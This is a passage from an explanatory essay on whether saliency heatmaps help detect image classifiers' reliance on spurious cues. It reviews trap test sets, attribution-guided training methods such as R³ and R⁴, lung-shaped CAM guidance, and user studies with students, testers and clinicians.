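In a similar 2019 test on skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues removed the lesions from the images and checked whether networks could still recognise melanoma. Sourget and colleagues point out that Bissoto's team trained and tested the networks on the same kind of altered image. Like the results from Xiao and colleagues' networks trained on covered images, these results can't show whether a network trained on complete images uses the surroundings.

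A "trap" test set tests the trained network on whole images. Artifacts such as rulers or coloured patches mostly accompany one diagnosis in the training set and the opposite one in the trap set. For example, rulers might appear in 80% of the malignant and 20% of the benign training images, but in 20% of the malignant and 80% of the benign trap images. A classifier that used only the ruler would then score 80% on an ordinary test set and 20% on the trap set, while one that ignored rulers would score about the same on both. If the images are unedited, image damage can't explain a drop in accuracy, but a difference in difficulty could, since malignant lesions photographed without a ruler may be less typical in other ways.

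Worst-group accuracy on ISIC is a weaker test than this because the dataset has no malignant lesions with a patch. Among the groups it does have, Nauta and colleagues' original classifier did worst on benign images without patches, which suggests only that it sometimes mistakes a benign lesion for a malignant one. The classifier also often failed on malignant lesions beside a patch, but this appeared only when the researchers pasted patches into the images.

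The lack of malignant images with patches also limits what the AUROC scores of Garg and colleagues can show. A classifier could score well on their images without patches and still label every malignant image with a patch benign. Malignant images with patches would also be a harder test for heatmaps, because the classifier's prediction would depend on whether it relied more on the lesion or the patch in the same picture.

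### Training a model to produce the right heatmap

Some researchers use heatmaps to change a model as well as to inspect it. If someone has marked the irrelevant part of each training image, the training procedure can penalise any attribution that falls there. The best-known version, called "right for the right reasons" or R³, minimises

loss = classification error + λ · ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + β · ‖θ‖²

Here m is a mask that is 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, ∇f(x) is the input gradient, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. θ stands for the model's weights, and λ and β set the strength of the penalties. The middle term is small when the gradient is close to zero on the irrelevant pixels.

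Ordinary training doesn't act on the heatmap, so a dark background is at least some evidence that the model ignores the background. After R³ training it is weaker evidence, because R³ lowers the loss for making the map dark whether or not the model ignores the background. For example, the earlier saturating function, 1 − e^(−5x), has a gradient of only 0.034 when the cue is at full strength. If training makes the curve steeper, to 1 − e^(−20x), that gradient falls to about 0.00000004 and the penalty almost disappears, but removing the cue still lowers the score by almost 1.

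*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses this weakness with a method called R⁴, which penalises the largest gradient within a set distance of the training image as the masked pixels change. A steep drop further along the curve therefore counts against the model if it lies within that distance. If the gradient stays below δ throughout that range, a change of size ε in the masked pixels can move the output by at most about δ · ε. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 10, for example, the limit is 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how much the output can change, which is close to a direct measure of reliance.

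Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. Rand-R⁴ samples random changes, Adv-R⁴ searches for the worst change, and Cert-R⁴ computes a guaranteed upper limit. They report worst-group accuracy and a fragility ratio. Fragility is how much the gradient in a region could vary under small changes to the image, and the ratio is the masked region's fragility divided by the relevant region's. A low ratio should mean the model is relatively insensitive to the masked region. The table gives results for skin lesions and for photographs of plants.

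| Training | ISIC: ratio | ISIC: worst group | Plants: ratio | Plants: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.933 | 51.7% | 0.909 | 52.5% |
| R³ | 0.835 | 63.0% | 0.970 | 64.8% |
| Rand-R⁴ | 0.869 | 78.2% | 0.984 | 66.5% |
| Adv-R⁴ | 0.889 | 66.7% | 0.733 | 79.2% |
| Cert-R⁴ | 0.842 | 71.5% | 0.914 | 82.3% |

Every form of guidance raised worst-group accuracy above that of ordinary training, so training on attributions can reduce reliance on a cue. But a better ratio did not reliably come with higher worst-group accuracy. R³ has the best ratio on ISIC but the lowest worst-group accuracy of the four guided methods. Ghitu and colleagues explain that it had become insensitive to both regions. Its average accuracy was nearly ten points below that of ordinary training. On the plant photographs, Cert-R⁴ has about the same ratio as ordinary training, but its worst-group accuracy is almost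 30 points higher. Some of these accuracies are very uncertain, with standard deviations of 20.6 points for R³ and 29.2 for Rand-R⁴ on the plant photographs.

The two measures did agree on handwritten digits with a planted cue. Cert-R⁴ lowered the ratio from 1.497 to 0.024 and raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 94.7%. An auditor who knew only the digit results might trust the ratio on medical images, where relying on it would have led them to choose the wrong method.

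### Lung-shaped heatmaps

A heatmap is even less informative when it serves as both the training target and the measure of success. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim to stop classifiers from relying on borders, text and other surroundings of the lungs. They train a discriminator network to tell real lung masks from the classifier's heatmaps and train the classifier to fool it, which makes the heatmaps look like lungs.

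The paper defines framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings change and the evidence stays the same, which is a definition of reliance on the surroundings. But it measures framing sensitivity as the share of the heatmap that lies outside the lung mask. Since training pushes the heatmap into the shape of a lung mask, this share should fall even if the predictions depend on the surroundings as much as before. The paper also proposes changing the background while preserving the lungs and checking whether the prediction stays stable. Only a test of that kind could show that reliance had fallen.

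The discriminator is also a weak test. Its input is only the map or the mask, not the X-ray, so it can check whether a map looks like a pair of lungs but not whether it fits the particular patient's lungs.

The heatmaps here come from class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which has a direct link to the class score. If F(u, v, c) is the activation of channel c at position (u, v) and w(c) is that channel's weight for the class, then

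A(u, v) = Σ_c F(u, v, c) · w(c)

class score = average of A(u, v) over all positions

A map confined to the lungs therefore shows that the score comes from the activations at the lungs' position in the last layer, but it does not prove that the score comes from the lungs. Those activations can contain information from elsewhere in the picture, as Wang and Lu found when they traced cues through networks trained on Waterbirds. A classifier trained to produce a lung-shaped map could carry information about a text marker to the lungs' position and use it there. Batchuluun and colleagues also set negative values to zero before passing the map to the discriminator, so a marker that lowers the class's score would not appear in it.

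The same group dropped the discriminator in a second paper, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and penalised the heatmap directly:

penalty = max(0, attribution outside the lungs − attribution inside the lungs)

This penalty is zero when at least half of the attribution falls inside the lungs, so a classifier could have 49% of it outside them without being penalized.

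Batchuluun and colleagues use a further penalty based on real changes to the image. They black out everything except the lungs, then blur the lungs, shuffle pieces of them, or halve their brightness. They penalise the classifier if one of these changes lowers the class score much more than the others do. This is meant to balance its use of texture, shape and brightness, but all three versions lack the surroundings, so any reliance on the surroundings cancels out. If removing the surroundings lowers the score by 3 and each change to the lungs lowers it by another 1, all three drops are 4 and the penalty is zero, although three quarters of each drop comes from the surroundings.

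With both penalties, a DenseNet-121's F1-score (a measure that combines missed cases and false positives) rose from 0.899 to 0.931. The training and test images came from the same collection of X-rays from several hospitals and countries, so a classifier could do well on both by using features that reveal an image's source, as the early COVID-19 detectors did. Removing the lungs from the test images, as Sourget and colleagues did, would show whether the retrained classifier can still identify the disease.

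## What people conclude from heatmaps

A person can misread an accurate heatmap, or trust an inaccurate one because it looks sensible. Whether people can use heatmaps to detect a spurious feature is therefore a separate question from whether the heatmaps reflect the model. User studies usually test whether heatmaps help people detect the feature by comparing people who see heatmaps with people who see only the model's predictions.

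### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known study comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

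The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier got the other two wrong, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME heatmaps and answered the questions again.

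| | Before heatmaps | After heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, but the task was easy. Snow is easy to see, and its presence matched all ten predictions, including the two errors. Before seeing any heatmaps, almost half of the students named snow, and 17 of the 27 distrusted the classifier. Some of the improvement may also come from looking at the photographs a second time, since no group answered twice without heatmaps. The study also didn't include a sound classifier, so it can't show whether heatmaps would have made students distrust one.

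*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used huskies and wolves again as one of three scenarios in a study of 1,150 people. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one group saw heatmaps while learning how the model behaved, another saw none, and a third saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, which were meant to be uninformative. The attribution methods helped much more in some scenarios than in others, so the fact that heatmaps can help people spot a model's reliance on snow is weak evidence that they will help with another cue.

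### Deciding whether to recommend a model

In their 2020 study using images of birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

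With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Ratings of the model that relied on the background varied widely, and some testers recommended it, even though most said the heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

The testers rejected a model trained on partly mislabelled images much more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods. They relied mainly on the predicted labels. People can easily recognise a wrong label, but a model that relies on a spurious feature may give the right label on every image that contains the usual cue. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't show how much the maps lowered the ratings of the spurious model.

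### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison in 2022, with 200 participants and a classifier of dog breeds. They told one group explicitly about potential spurious features and told the other nothing. About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the subject. They rated the model for deployment on the same five-point scale, using one of four kinds of information:

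- SmoothGrad heatmaps.
- Concept scores, which TCAV computes for named features.
- The training images with the most influence on the model's error for a given test image.
- The model's predictions alone.

The table shows the median ratings.

| Information | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
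| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among participants who did not know about the cues, every kind of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, and the effects were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants doubted the model but did not reject it. Training images also lowered the normal model's rating to 3, which suggests that the images made people more cautious in general.

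Among participants who knew about the spurious cues, only those shown concept scores rejected the model that relied on them. Participants shown SmoothGrad heatmaps did not differ significantly from those shown only the model's predictions.

The medians are less clear-cut than this conclusion suggests. Informed participants rated the normal model one point higher than the spurious one both with SmoothGrad (4 against 3) and with concept scores (3 against 2). Heatmaps may therefore have helped them tell the models apart nearly as well as concept scores did, but led them to rate both models higher. One-point differences are also hard to interpret, because informed participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model a point *higher* than the normal one, perhaps by chance.

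### Why concept scores worked better

To compute a concept score for a hospital tag, the user first collects images that contain the tag. TCAV then trains a linear classifier to separate these images from others, using the activations h in one of the network's layers. The classifier's weights v give the direction in which the activations move when a tag is present. The sensitivity of class k to the tag is

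sensitivity = ∇ₕf_k(h) · v

where ∇ₕf_k(h) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. A positive value means that making the activations more "tag-like" raises the class score.

TCAV gives the user a chart with a score for each concept. Someone who has heard that tags may be a problem can look up the score for tags. With a heatmap, the same person has to find the tag in the image, decide whether it is highlighted brightly enough to matter, and consider whether a normal model's map would highlight it too. In the planted-cue experiments, SmoothGrad maps often highlighted tags the model did not use, while TCAV was less prone to false alarms. These differences probably explain the different ratings, though the study did not test this directly.

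Concept scores have this advantage only if someone has already thought of the cue. When Adebayo and colleagues left the cue out of the list of concepts, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal the model's reliance on it. The success of concept scores therefore supports using a numerical measure to test for a named cue, but does little to support using heatmaps to find unknown ones.

### Predicting the output and checking the label

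Other studies measure whether heatmaps help people predict what a model will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results on them. Half also saw LRP maps of these similar photographs.

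Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer out of 14. The heatmaps led people to mention the highlighted features, but Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this distracted participants from properties that heatmaps rarely show.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 members of the public judge whether a network's label for a picture was correct. Everyone saw the network's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. The table shows average accuracy on a mix of ordinary pictures and pictures altered to fool the network. Extremal perturbation, an attribution method, searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score.

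| Information added to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The map of the most noticeable object came from a separate program that did not use the classifier, yet it helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, all three kinds of heatmap improved people's accuracy. They probably helped by directing attention to the object, which makes a label easier to check but doesn't show how the network chose it.

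Two thirds of the pictures in the experiment had wrong labels, so someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67% if the pictures were evenly mixed. Every group scored lower than this on dog breeds.

Neither task measures whether people detect spurious features. If a classifier recognises a horse by a watermark, the label "horse" is still correct, so a participant who becomes suspicious of the watermark and rejects the label is marked wrong.

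### When a good heatmap doesn't help

Heatmaps might fail to help because they are inaccurate or because people can't use them. To separate these explanations, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) used artificial "oracle" heatmaps whose patterns closely matched the correct answers. Participants, all with machine learning experience, compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from mislabelled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants chose which model was more likely to classify each of 12 pictures correctly.

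Participants were right 67.8% of the time without heatmaps and 75.6% of the time with the oracle maps. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Participants given SmoothGrad maps scored 80.0% when they saw the maps only during training and 48.9% when they also saw them during the test. Neither score differed significantly from the 67.8% without heatmaps after correction for multiple comparisons.

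The oracle maps helped people describe the problem. In their written answers, 41.7% of oracle users mentioned how the models behaved on cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without heatmaps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. A heatmap can therefore help people notice a fault without improving their decisions about individual images. An auditor who plans to test the suspected fault may find the description more useful than better decisions about individual images.

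### Clinicians and biased models

Medical writers often expect explanations to expose a model's faults. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, write that explanations allow physicians to detect reliance on artifacts or institutional biases. A 2023 experiment casts doubt on this. University of Michigan researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure (*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Half of them saw heatmaps of chest X-rays alongside the model's predictions.

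The clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without a model. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover, even when the maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

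This is a harder test than the husky study because the clinicians had to diagnose a patient while judging the model. A clinician who saw a highlighted bone also had to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and that age was influencing the diagnosis too much.

Bias can be just as hard to see when people compare two models directly. In *Do explanations expose bias?* (2025), Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues trained three face-recognition models: one on balanced data, one on data that showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and one on data that showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. Forty people compared LRP maps from a fair and a biased model in 32 trials. When the bias involved dark-skinned faces, they chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When it involved light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005).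 That p-value may be too small, because a simple binomial test treats repeated choices by one person as independent. Pose also affects the whole face, so even a faithful heatmap might not show the bias clearly.

Some results with clinicians are much more positive. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, cutting their errors from about 30 to one. But they had already seen every scan once before they saw the heatmaps, and the study measured how well they found cancer, not whether they could recognise a flawed model.

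*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps can improve people's performance but quite commonly have no effect or even worsen it. Heatmaps helped less often in tasks about the image, such as making a diagnosis, than in tasks about the AI. Detecting a spurious feature is a task about the AI, so poor results in diagnosis may understate how useful heatmaps are to an auditor.

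### How an audit differs from a user study

A real auditor could have several advantages over these participants, including more relevant expertise. The Michigan clinicians understood X-rays but were not necessarily trained to look for shortcuts, while the machine-learning students in the husky study needed no specialist knowledge to recognise snow. An audit of a medical model needs both medical knowledge and an understanding of shortcuts, possibly from two people working together.

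An auditor can also look at far more images. If a hospital tag appears on 5% of scans, the chance of seeing no tag is 60% in a random sample of ten scans but only 0.6% in a sample of 100. Physicians in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2024) said they would need to see many more predictions before deciding how far to trust a tool with heatmaps. But Cooke and colleagues list the need for experts to review large sets of maps by hand as a drawback of the approach.

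A reference model, meaning a matching model known to ignore the cue, would help an auditor recognise false alarms. The participants in the blinded study rated models on a scale without one. Rodrigues and colleagues showed maps from a fair model beside maps from a biased one, but did not say which was which. An auditor who knew which model was the reference could look for consistent differences across many images.

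The wording of the question also matters. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they trusted the model's classification. Such ratings measure approval, and a neat map of the object could earn a high score even if the model relied on the background. A deployment rating is more relevant, but it can hide a useful suspicion, because a score of 3 doesn't show that the person noticed a highlighted tag worth testing.

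None of these studies let participants test a suspicion by editing an image and watching the prediction change. A student who suspected that the classifier relied on snow, for example, could not replace the snow with grass to check. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent this kind of freedom. The agent proposes possible biases in a classifier, runs experiments on it and revises its list based on the scores. A comparable study of people could let every auditor edit images but give heatmaps to only half of the auditors. Comparing how many planted cues each group found, and how much time it spent on false alarms, would show whether heatmaps help people decide what to test.
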